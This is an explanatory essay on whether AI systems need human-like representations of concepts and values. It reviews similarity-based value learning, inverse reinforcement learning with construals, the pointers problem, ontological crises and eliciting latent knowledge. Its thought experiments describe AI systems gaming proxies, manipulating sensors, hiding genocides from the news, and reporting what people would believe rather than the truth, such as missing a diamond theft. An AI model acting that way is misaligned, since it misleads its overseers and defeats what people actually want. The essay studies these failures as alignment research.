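Difficulty is the clear exception. Models with more human-like similarities did no better at predicting which new actions people find hard, and did somewhat worse by the full-table measure. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends on a person's own abilities, so an average rating doesn't reflect a shared standard.

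That may be right, but it is a problem for the published paper, which aims to let a system learn any given person's values. If the explanation holds, similarity to the average person stops helping where individuals differ most. The researchers suggest that alignment with one particular individual might help in such cases, but nobody has tested this with these data. People's own similarities evidently did carry some information about difficulty, since the learner's choices among new actions had a mean difficulty rating of 66 with the human table, against 43 with an irrelevant table. The models that resembled people more had not picked up that information.

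The other exceptions come from the first phase, when the learner is still receiving feedback. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with better-aligned tables took slightly more bad actions (correlations between 0.095 and 0.218), whereas safe exploration should mean fewer.

Wynn and colleagues found that most of the extra bad actions were rated just under 50. The better-aligned learners took far fewer actions rated near 0, and their mean reward was higher for all four values. This explanation is reasonably convincing. A learner that picks ten actions rated 48 has a higher count of bad actions than one that picks three rated 5, but most people would prefer the first. However, this also means that the count is a poor measure of safety, and the paper relies on it elsewhere when it supports the argument.

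### Moving a model towards people

Comparing different models does not establish causation, so the researchers also changed the similarity tables directly. They gradually blended human similarity ratings into each language model's own until only the human ratings remained. Every model's performance improved significantly on all measures as the share of human ratings grew.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the learner, the actions and the starting model stay the same. But the table of human similarity ratings adds information about what people approve of as well as making the model more humanlike, since someone who rates how similar two actions are will naturally consider whether both are nasty. Blending in a table computed from the moral ratings alone, as in the simulations, might have helped even more. Testing this would have compared the effect of likeness to people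 with the effect of fit to their values.

The paper's control experiment comes close to such a comparison. Wynn and colleagues built a table from the number of characters in each description, so that two actions count as similar if their descriptions are about equally long. They also defined an arbitrary "value" that rewards longer descriptions. They then used each table for both tasks.

| Similarities | What the learner must learn | Mean score, with feedback | Bad actions | Mean score, new actions | Bad actions |
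|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human | Text length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

On new actions, the learner with the text-length table took 438 immoral actions, compared with 18 for the learner with the human table. This shows that not just any table will work. It doesn't show that the table must be human, because text length has almost nothing to do with morality.

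Text length fails even on the distinctions reading, because a learner that uses only text length can't tell apart two actions whose descriptions are equally long. For example, "Refuse to pay a taxi after it gives you a ride to work" and "Demand your kids to be quiet during the birthday party" both have 54 characters.

The lower half of the table is more telling. While it was getting feedback, the learner with the text-length table did better at the length task than the learner with human similarities, 80.4 against 70.2. A table derived from the target beat a human one, as the theory predicts. (On new actions the order reversed, which the researchers put down to a few runs with an unlucky split of the actions. More often, they found, the length table did as well or better there too.)

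The learner with human similarities still reached 70.2 on text length, even though those similarities contain almost no information about text length. The learner had evidently memorised much of what it learned, since it then did badly on new actions.

### Nine language models play the game themselves

So far the language models had only supplied similarities for a simpler learner to use. In an experiment in the published paper's appendix, nine of them played the bandit game directly, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. In each round, the model received a list of past actions and their rewards, then ten numbered actions, and had to reply with the number of the one that would earn the most.

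The nine language models hardly ever chose an immoral action. The worst averaged 2.9 immoral actions over the whole learning process, and most averaged less than 1. The kernel learner that used people's own similarity judgments averaged 38 while it was learning. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because a language model doesn't choose by Thompson sampling and has already learned a great deal about what people approve of before the experiment starts.

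Alignment correlated only weakly with mean reward (0.1) and with the number of immoral actions (−0.16). The researchers also asked the models to rate the morality of each action. Models with more human-like similarities gave slightly more human-like ratings, with a correlation of −0.149 between alignment and squared error.

Wynn and colleagues call these correlations statistically significant, and the one with mean reward has a p-value of 0.013. A correlation of 0.1 needs roughly 600 data points to reach that p-value, so here too they must have counted each run, not each model, as a data point. With only nine data points, one per model, a correlation of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from zero.

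The researchers attribute the weak correlations to a ceiling effect, because all nine models behave almost perfectly and leave little variation for alignment to explain. Similarly, if an exam is so easy that nearly everyone gets full marks, the marks will hardly correlate with how much anyone studied, even if studying matters a lot. The weak correlations are therefore not evidence that human-like representations don't help language models.

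The ceiling is a much bigger problem for the claim that human-like representations are necessary. That claim depends on whether a system can do well without them, so the correlation hardly matters. By the researchers' own measures, GPT-4 does very well on this task with an alignment of 0.396. If a system needs some minimum level of alignment to learn to act on these values, that minimum must be lower than 0.396, and calling it "human-like" would overstate the resemblance.

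In a second awkward case, from the earlier version of the paper, GPT-3.5's similarities correlated with people's at only 0.147, yet the kernel learner that used them still performed well. The researchers list this as a limitation.

A defender of the necessity claim can fairly answer that value alignment means more than good behaviour in a game whose actions involve things like taxis and birthday presents, and that the models' training may have covered most of these actions or similar ones. But this answer applies equally to the results that favour the claim, because the kernel learners faced the same 50 actions. If good scores on those actions don't show value alignment in GPT-4, better scores with a human table don't show it in the kernel learners.

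The sample is also skewed toward models that had been extensively trained to behave as people like. Wynn and colleagues tried another 28 language models that had not been trained as chatbots, but these refused to answer, particularly when the question was more ethically loaded. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining models' good conduct comes from their training to behave as people like and how much from what they had learned about people's concepts before it.

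The researchers could instead have rewarded the models for matching one eccentric person, someone who thinks it outrageous to wear a scary costume to a costume party but sees nothing wrong with stealing a quarter. The models' prior knowledge would then have misled them, and they would have had to learn from feedback, which is the kind of learning the theory is about. Wynn and colleagues say the field may need a harder task.

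Later work suggests that actions people disagree about would be a harder test. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares language models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and finds that the models reproduce human judgments only where people largely agree. Wynn and colleagues averaged 20 ratings per action, which hides such disagreement. A test could also use actions on which different kinds of good conflict. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) reports that some language models mix up moral, grammatical and economic good, which people keep apart. A model that does this could do well on everyday actions but fail on one that is profitable and wrong.

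### People and models answered different questions

The alignment scores are less solid than their three decimal places suggest, because people and the GPT models answered different questions. People rated how *similar* two actions are, with 100 meaning the same. The GPT models were prompted to rate how *related* two "concepts" are, from "unrelated" to "highly related". Keeping a lost wallet and returning it are closely related, but they are opposite actions. A model that answered both questions correctly would rate that pair high for relatedness and might rate it low for similarity.

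*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method as asking people and models the same question. Wynn and colleagues did not do this, so some of the gap between GPT-4 and people may come from differences in wording. GPT-4's true alignment could be well above 0.396, which would make it a weaker counterexample to the claim that human-like representations are necessary for sharing human values. The favourable correlations have the same flaw, because they compare models that answered the relatedness question with embedding models that answered no question.

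*Beyond Value Benchmarks* shows one way to avoid the mismatch. It had 35 people and 12 language models sort the same 140 moral statements into the same nine columns, then compared the resulting structures.

Even a well-worded question measures only what a model types. Evidence from inside the models is mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines internal activity and reports that language models separate moral concepts much as people do, and that they learn to do so before they are trained to be helpful. That would support the defender's suspicion that typed ratings understate how closely models resemble people. But *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 models and finds that they often fail to separate opposed moral categories, whatever their size or stage of training. If that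 is right, many models behave acceptably without representing moral categories as humans do.

People's similarity judgments don't fit neatly into a kernel either. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that these judgments break the rules any measure of distance must obey. One such rule is symmetry, which requires A to be as close to B as B is to A. A kernel must also be symmetric, so Wynn and colleagues assumed that people's ratings are too and collected each pair only once. Their table of human judgments therefore can't show any asymmetry in how people compare things.

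### What later studies add

No direct replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026, but two studies test parts of the idea on newer language models. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked whether the similarity between a model's internal representations of values determines how training on one value spreads to others. They trained four models on one value at a time, taken from the AI company Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They measured how far each model moved towards or away from 66 values, using scenarios in which two values conflict.

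To predict how training on one value would spread to others, Liu and colleagues compared the model's internal activity when it applied one value with its activity when it applied another. The best of these measures had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual spread, compared with 0.05 for a measure based on the values' written descriptions. So real language models show, at least in part, the central mechanism of the learning argument, which is that training on one value carries over to others the model treats as similar. But Liu and colleagues measured similarity only within the models and did not check whether it resembles people's. A developer could use these measures to foresee side effects of training without knowing anything about human similarity judgments.

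Li and colleagues did try to make models more human internally. Using the same 251,334 moral annotations, they trained models either to give the right answers or to organise moral concepts internally as people do. Training the internal organisation improved the models' explicit judgments less but made them harder to trick with disguised harmful requests, whereas training on answers made them easier to trick. Both methods used the same human data, unlike those compared in the Princeton experiments, so the benefit can't come from extra information about what people think. However, the annotations record people's moral judgments, so the training moved the models towards people's moral categories and not towards their similarity judgments in general.

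## Mistaking what people want by mistaking how they see the situation

In the Princeton experiments, people rated each action, and the learner received those ratings as scores. Outside the laboratory, an AI system often has to infer what people want by watching their actions. This is harder because people's actions also depend on how they see their situation. Someone who stands in a bike lane probably hasn't noticed it, but an observer who assumes that everybody notices bike lanes might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

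The example comes from Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that AI systems must align their concepts with people's before they can align their values. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also worked on the December 2023 paper, but this paper's argument doesn't depend on how a learner generalises from one action to another, so it would still apply to a system whose similarity judgments were perfect.

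### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way: an observer watches somebody act and infers which reward function that person is pursuing. With Bayes' rule,

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ).

Here ζ is the record of where the person was and what they did at each step, R is a candidate reward function, and P(R) is how plausible R was before the observer saw ζ. To get P(ζ | R), the observer works out how a good but slightly erratic planner with reward R would behave, then multiplies the probabilities that this planner would take each step the person took.

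To infer what a person wants from their actions, an observer has to know where each action leads. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state after each action. In a city, T is roughly the street map plus a list of which doors open. Standard methods use the true T, which amounts to assuming that the person knows the map as well as the observer does.

People usually plan with something simpler. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call this simplified picture a construal. Formally, a construal c is a selection from the cause-and-effect relations in a task, such as "if I walk into the sofa, I stop". Its value is

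VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the plan that looks best under the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real task, and |c| is the number of relations the person has to keep in mind. A good construal therefore leaves out whatever wouldn't improve the plan enough to be worth the effort. Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then say how aware they had been of each obstacle. The whole maze was visible throughout, but people were more aware of the obstacles that the formula picked out as worth considering.

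Rane and colleagues add the construal to the inference. Their observer infers the reward together with T̃, the version of the map that the person is planning with:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ).

A step now counts as evidence for a reward if it would make sense to somebody who wanted that reward and believed T̃.

### Alice's coffee

In Rane and colleagues' main example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. She would much rather go to a family bakery than to a fast food place, where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food place. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast food place.

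An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of inference can give different results. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether Alice prefers the bakery and, separately, even odds on whether she knows about unlocked doors. She has a 95% chance of going to the place she likes best among those she thinks she can reach, and otherwise goes to the other place. The bakery is in a courtyard on the first and third trips and opens onto the street on the second.

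| Trips seen so far | Chance she prefers the bakery, if the observer assumes she knows the map | Chance she prefers the bakery, if the observer infers her map too |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food | 5% | 34.5% |
| Fast food, bakery | 50% | 90.9% |
| Fast food, bakery, fast food | 5% | 90.5% |

After one trip, the joint observer weighs four combinations of what Alice prefers and whether she knows about the door. A trip to the fast food place has a probability of 0.05 if she prefers the bakery and knows about the door, and 0.95 under each of the other three combinations. The two combinations in which she prefers the bakery make up 1.0 of the total of 2.9, so the joint observer gives that preference a probability of 34.5%. This leaves her preference uncertain but avoids the other observer's false confidence. The second trip reveals her preference, because she goes to the bakery when it is plainly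 within reach.

### How much an observer can lose

To measure what is at stake, Rane and colleagues borrow a bound from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), who derived it in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* for learners whose environment works differently from the expert's:

|v_joint − v_reward-only| ≤ γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁.

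The left side is the difference in how well two learners do on the real task, one of which took the construal into account while the other didn't. The right side has three ingredients:

- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 110 times larger.
- |R|max is the largest reward or penalty available in a single step.
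- The last factor compares the two maps. For every action a in every state s, add up the differences between the true probabilities of what happens next and the probabilities the person plans with, then take the worst case. Alice is certain that pushing the door would leave her outside, and in fact it would let her in. That is a difference of 1 for each of the two outcomes, so the total is 2, the highest possible.

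Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk of ignoring construals grows rapidly as any of these increases. But the formula only gives an upper bound on the loss, and in Alice's case that bound is too high to be informative. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 180, but total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so no two learners can differ by more than 20.

A high bound also doesn't show that the observer loses anything. If Alice is mistaken only about a door on a street she would never use, the last factor is still 2, but the observer loses nothing. The bound is more useful when a person's construal is close enough to the truth, because it then guarantees that an observer who ignores the construal loses little.

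### Simulated walkers and a hundred people

Rane and colleagues therefore also looked for the gap in simulations. They built three small grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and three-by-three blue blocks. Most squares in a block stopped movement, but a few light blue ones, called notches, let a walker through. The simulated walkers preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood notches or treated every block as solid. These combinations gave four scenarios, each with one path per grid.

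The two methods did about equally well when the walker understood notches. They differed when the walker preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and so reached the pink goal in only one of the three grids. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the reward-only method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow.

This shows that the mistake can happen, but the test was easy for the joint method because Rane and colleagues gave it the right list of possible construals. They acknowledge that such a simple hard-coded model would not be enough in real settings, where countless features could matter.

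They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. In the hard case, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the other three. People's answers about preference correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the reward-only method's.

Each correlation is based on only four data points, one per scenario, so the difference between 0.970 and 0.757 could easily be chance. It comes mainly from the one scenario that the reward-only method gets badly wrong. The 70% is better evidence because it is well above the 50% expected from guessing. However, the instructions told participants that notches are hard to see, that some walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a goal might therefore seem inaccessible. The study shows that most people can reason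 about somebody else's construal after a hint, though 30% still get it wrong. How often people reason this way unprompted remains untested here.

### Knowing Alice's map without adopting it

Rane and colleagues conclude that "agents need to align their representation of a situation with that of humans", wording that suits the matching reading. But their joint observer, the one that succeeds, keeps the true map, with the unlocked door, and also represents Alice's map, without the door, to explain her steps. The reward-only observer also knows the true map, so the joint observer's picture of the city is no more like Alice's. The joint observer differs only in also representing what Alice believes, which is what the modelling reading requires.

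Sharing someone's picture of the world does help in working out what that person wants. With the numbers above, an observer whose only map is Alice's would infer her preference slightly better, at 95% after three trips compared with 90.5%, because it never considers the possibility that she knows about the door.

But suppose Alice asks the matching observer to fetch her something from her favourite place. It knows she wants the bakery, but it believes nobody can get in, so it comes back with fast food. The joint observer walks through the unlocked building to the bakery, and can also tell her that the door is open. The matching observer also couldn't explain why a neighbour cuts through the building every morning, since no preference explains why somebody would keep walking into what it takes to be a wall.

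Young children are another reason to distinguish representing the world as humans do from modelling how another person represents it. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose treating a person's understanding of other minds as a small programming language, with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". One language they compare is that of a hypothetical three-year-old who can't represent false beliefs. If some children are like this, they have human representations of doors and bakeries but would still misread Alice.

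A language model can represent both the facts of a situation and what someone believes about it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a jug with oat milk and doesn't see a colleague swap it for almond milk. Linear classifiers could decode from the model's internal activity both what was in the jug and what Noor thought was in it. They could decode the truth from many parts of the network, but Noor's belief only from a specific group in the middle layers, with over 80% accuracy. The model answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly. When Zhu and colleagues pushed its activity towards "Noor believes this, but it is false", that rose to 66%, although its accuracy on stories without a false belief fell from 95% to 85%.

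Representing a person's mistaken belief is of little use unless the system also takes the mistake into account when it acts. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied recorded conversations between programmers and AI coding agents, and judged about 47% of the programmers' instructions to be incomplete or wrong for the task. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In a typical example, a user sees an error about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it, but the package is already there and the program is running in the wrong environment, so reinstalling it doesn't fix the error.

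Ruan and colleagues then tested six models on 390 constructed cases of this kind. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to infer the user's belief before proposing a solution raised its average solution score from about 24 to 37 out of 100, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 26. Giving the models a different user's belief made their solutions worse on average. However, Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on one of the four kinds of task when told to infer the user's belief. The scoring also rewards solutions that deal with the user's mistake, so telling a model to think about the user's belief partly tells it what the graders are looking for. Still, none of the models had to share the user's mistake to improve.

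Even modelling Alice's construal isn't always necessary. When the bakery opens onto the street, an observer who doesn't consider her construal will still infer her preference correctly. An AI system could rely on situations like that, or ask her what she wants. It needs to model her construal when her behaviour or instructions come from a mistaken view of the situation and it has no better evidence of what she wants.

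### A missing fact or a missing concept

Alice has the concept of an unlocked building but is wrong about whether this one is unlocked. Ho and colleagues' definition keeps the states, actions and utilities of the real task and changes only which states the actions lead to, and Rane and colleagues' experiments follow it. Alice and her observer therefore agree on what a bakery is before the inference starts. The formula cannot represent someone who divides the world into different concepts, which is the situation that the phrase "concept alignment" suggests.

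Researchers had already studied problems like Alice's as cases of false belief. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together. In one case, a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The walker may be avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. In another case, the walker chooses doughnuts on two trips out of three, but the program still estimates a 59% chance that the walker really prefers the café.

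*Concept Alignment*, a companion paper by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), argues for shared concepts in the fuller sense. In one of its examples, a young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more. Because the child has no concept of volume, the child and the adult may find it hard to agree on a fair division. In another example, a follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton mean such different things by "motion" that neither can assess the other's claims. The paper argues that if people with different concepts can't discuss what is fair or worth investigating, a machine with alien concepts has no hope of sharing our values.

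Those are real conceptual differences, but the juice example doesn't show that the two sides need the same concepts. A parent who knows how the child sees the juice can pour it into two identical glasses, and then both will think the division is fair. The parent does this by understanding the child's mistake, and would do worse by making it too. The parent does need concepts rich enough to describe both views, and the child, who lacks them, couldn't do the same for the parent.

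*Concept Alignment* also uses the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and the speaker's behaviour can't settle which. Rane and colleagues infer that fluent language isn't enough to show that a chatbot means what we mean, and that people and machines need a shared underlying conceptual structure. They similarly object that training on human feedback changes a model's behaviour without anyone knowing what it does to the model's concepts.

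Quine's argument also applies to people, though. Nobody can rule out that their neighbour means "undetached rabbit part" by "rabbit", yet people still cooperate. The paper's stated goal is communication with AI that is "functionally equivalent to natural language communication among humans". This goal concerns how a system communicates, and a system could in principle meet it without sharing our concepts.

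### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

The joint method succeeds because it considers only a few explanations of what Alice does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the problem without such limits. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer has to recover both R and p from the behaviour, π = p(R), alone.

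This is impossible without further assumptions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward, if only one that ignores the reward altogether. Three explanations fit everything Alice will ever do:

- She wants nothing in particular, and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly.
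- She wants to avoid everything she does, and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it.

More data about the person's behavior doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many explanations fit, makes matters worse. The three absurd explanations are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated, because it has to say which biases they have and how strong each one is. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, about as simple, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. An observer who picks the mirror image will try to give Alice the opposite of what she wants.

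Construals don't solve this problem. If an observer may attribute any map to Alice, she might hate coffee and think the fast food place is a library. The joint method avoids this because Rane and colleagues let it consider only two maps and assumed that Alice plans sensibly with whichever she has. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because they define what counts as a reasonable preference or an understandable mistake, and an observer can't learn them from behaviour alone.

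People can infer one another's preferences and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions. This is the best support for human-like representations in the argument from behaviour. Perhaps people understand each other because they are alike. Alice's friend, for example, may guess that she missed the door because he would have missed it too. A system that noticed everything would have no experience of missing things, so it might think it more likely that Alice dislikes bakeries than that she missed the door.

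But such a system lacks knowledge about people, which it could have without being like them. An optician with perfect eyesight can work out which letters a short-sighted patient will misread. The system's expectations about which wants and mistakes are likely in humans would have to be roughly right, and so would resemble those of a good human judge, but this resemblance concerns only how the system represents people. It can represent doors, streets and coffee in any way, however strange, provided that it can also work out how they look to Alice.

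It also isn't obvious whose assumptions the system should adopt. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people change their minds about what is rational when somebody argues with them.

### Representing how one particular person reasons

One response is to give a system a description of the individual. Gulaya (2026) tried this in *Beyond Recall* with 14 historical figures, from Saint Augustine to the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša. A program read half of each person's autobiography and wrote about 5,000 words describing how that person tends to reason. A language model then predicted how the person responded to situations in the other half, and a panel of five language models scored its predictions from 1 to 5.

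For the nine people the model had the least information about, this description and a list of facts together raised the average score by 0.89 points. The model received only extra text, so it was modelling these people without any change to its own representations.

The gain is modest. These nine started at 2 or below, so on average they still scored below 3, the score for a prediction in the right domain with the wrong outcome. The description alone added 0.68 points, less than the 0.91 added by reading the raw half of the autobiography. In a separate comparison, the right person's description added 0.35 points, a randomly chosen other person's added 0.15, and one chosen to be a bad fit lowered the score by 0.25. The content of the description therefore matters, though a stranger's may still help because people share some patterns of behaviour. Gulaya, who develops one of the systems in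 the comparison, says the study measures prediction and does not test whether better prediction leads an AI to act as the person would want.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems which make important decisions for people should reason as those people do and explain that reasoning truthfully. In their survey of 150 Americans, a clear majority preferred an AI with human-like reasoning over equally accurate alternatives in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. The survey's wording probably contributed to this preference, since it described the human-like system as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person" and the machine-like one as possibly "unfamiliar or foreign".

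This argument is about which systems people will trust, and a system can share someone's values even if that person doesn't trust it. The argument is also limited as an account of trust, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) finds that shared reasoning matters particularly when people want advice, but that they may not let an AI act for them even when it shares their reasoning or agrees with their decision.

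Keswani and colleagues also want an AI that reasons as the user would "given sufficient time and information", rather than one that copies how the user thinks now. With enough information, Alice would know about the door.

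## Values that refer to things in a human picture of the world

Alice and her observer at least agreed about what a bakery is. A machine that divides the world into quite different things than people do may have no concept of the thing a person values.

People care about friendship, health and freedom, which they cannot observe directly but infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that human values are mostly functions of latent variables in people's own models of the world. If so, a value is well defined only within a model that contains its variables.

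People care about how things are, not just how things look to them. Someone whose brother vanished ten years ago wants him to be alive and happy, even if they will never find out. So a machine meant to serve people's values can't aim at their impressions. But people care about brothers and happiness rather than molecules, and they had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. A complete physical description of the world therefore doesn't settle how good the world is until somebody specifies which parts of the description refer to brothers or happiness. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in the machine's model of it, corresponds to the variables in a person's model.

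### Why ranking possible worlds is not enough

An obvious approach is to ask. The machine shows someone pictures from several possible worlds, the person ranks the worlds, and the machine learns what they prefer. In Wentworth's example, some of these worlds contain a genocide in a country that gets little attention. Suppose the person scores three worlds like this:

| World | Genocide | Mass graves in the pictures | Person's score |
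|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 10 |
| B | Yes | No | 10 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The rule "avoid worlds where mass graves appear in the news" fits all three scores, while "avoid genocide" gives the wrong score for B. A machine that picks the rule with the better fit can satisfy that rule by keeping genocides out of the news instead of preventing them. More rankings of this kind won't help, because each new world like B adds evidence for the wrong rule.

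More pictures might reveal this particular genocide, but nobody can inspect a whole world, and the machine can't pick out the pictures that matter without information about what the person values. The person could rank the machine's possible actions instead. Wentworth objects that people can't predict everything a powerful machine's actions would lead to, and that their model of the world may not include some of those actions, just as a premodern farmer's didn't include genetic engineering. Watching what people choose, as the observer watched Alice, wouldn't reveal everything they value either. Most people care somewhat about strangers whose lives they can't affect, and none of their choices shows how much.

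The machine could adopt the person's model. The person's values would then be well defined, but the machine's predictions would be no better than the person's. If the machine keeps its own model, it predicts well, but somebody has to link that model to the variables in the person's model.

Richard Ngo, in a comment on Wentworth's essay, objected that a very capable AI will understand what people mean by ordinary English words, and that this understanding ought to supply the link. The objection has become more persuasive since 2020 because language models can now discuss friendship at length. Wentworth replied that a system may understand a request perfectly and still not do what the person meant. For example, someone might offer to press a button in return for a fusion power plant design from a system trained to maximise presses of that button. The system may deliver a design with a side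 effect that the person will notice only after pressing it. To train the system to care about what people mean, developers have to know where it represents that meaning.

Another commenter pointed out that "understanding" could mean two things here. The system's variables might refer to the same things in the world as a person's words do, or the system might just be very good at predicting how people use those words. As with "gavagai", accurately predicting how people use a word doesn't establish what it refers to.

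### When an agent replaces its own model

A single agent can face the same problem when it learns something new. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by how the atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function assigns a number to every state in the old model but not to states in the new one.

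A goal defined in terms of sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. But they are only a proxy for what the designer wants, and the agent might manipulate them, much as the machine in Wentworth's example might suppress the news.

De Blanc instead looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The utility of a new state x is then

U′(x) = U(φ(x)).

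If x corresponds only partly to several old states, φ gives each old state s a probability, and U′(x) is the average:

U′(x) = Σ φ(s | x) U(s).

In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and its sensors report whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To find φ, de Blanc's program also looks for a second map that goes from the old cells to the new ones. It searches for a pair of maps that lets each model stand in for the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a step there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and for the sensor reports. The best φ from ten runs was:

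| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so U was 1 for old cell 4 and 0 for the others. The formula gives U′ = 1 for new cell 5 and 0 for the rest, as most people would expect.

A small change to the goal makes the result much worse. Suppose the agent is a nursing robot that should stand beside a patient's bed, which it believed was in old cell 3. Then U′ is 0.496 for new cell 3 and 1 for new cell 4, so the robot goes to cell 4. But the bed may well be in new cell 3, in which case the robot will stay one cell away from the patient permanently while getting the highest utility it can. The 0.496 reflects uncertainty about which old cell the middle one used to be, because the program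 fitted φ to steps and end walls and had no information about beds.

De Blanc's program found several local optima, and in some cases more than one map between the old and new models would tie for best. Suppose the old model has two hidden states, "happy" and "pretending to be happy", which produce the same smile and behave identically in every other way the model covers. The new model has two such states as well. One map matches them correctly and another swaps them, but both give the same predictions, so they score the same on de Blanc's criterion. If U is 1 for "happy" and 0 for "pretending to be happy", the correct map leads the agent to make people happy and the swapped map leads it to make them pretend.

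De Blanc describes the method as a first attempt that is too slow for large models and works only for agents whose sensors stay the same. The harder problem for value alignment is that a map can preserve everything an agent needs to make predictions and still lose what made a state valuable.

### Translating what a system knows, or guessing what people would believe

Developers could try to learn the map from examples instead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why that is difficult. They imagine an AI that operates the defences of a vault that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good only because a thief has put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict such a video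 correctly, the AI's model must somehow encode the screen.

The developers therefore train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* works out the answer from what the AI's model encodes. For instance, if the model stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. Like de Blanc's φ, the translator is a mapping, but from a machine's states to a person's. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

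| Situation | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft visible on camera | Yes | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a screen | No | No | Yes |

Both are right about every case in training. If the people who label the cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it makes the same mistake.

The human simulator is the more humanlike of the two. It contains a model of how people picture the vault and reasons within that model as a person would, which is why the screen fools it. It also satisfies the modelling reading, since it represents what people would believe. An AI that saw the vault only as people do would be no better, because it could not notice an attack that people don't understand, such as one that exploits an obscure property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory.

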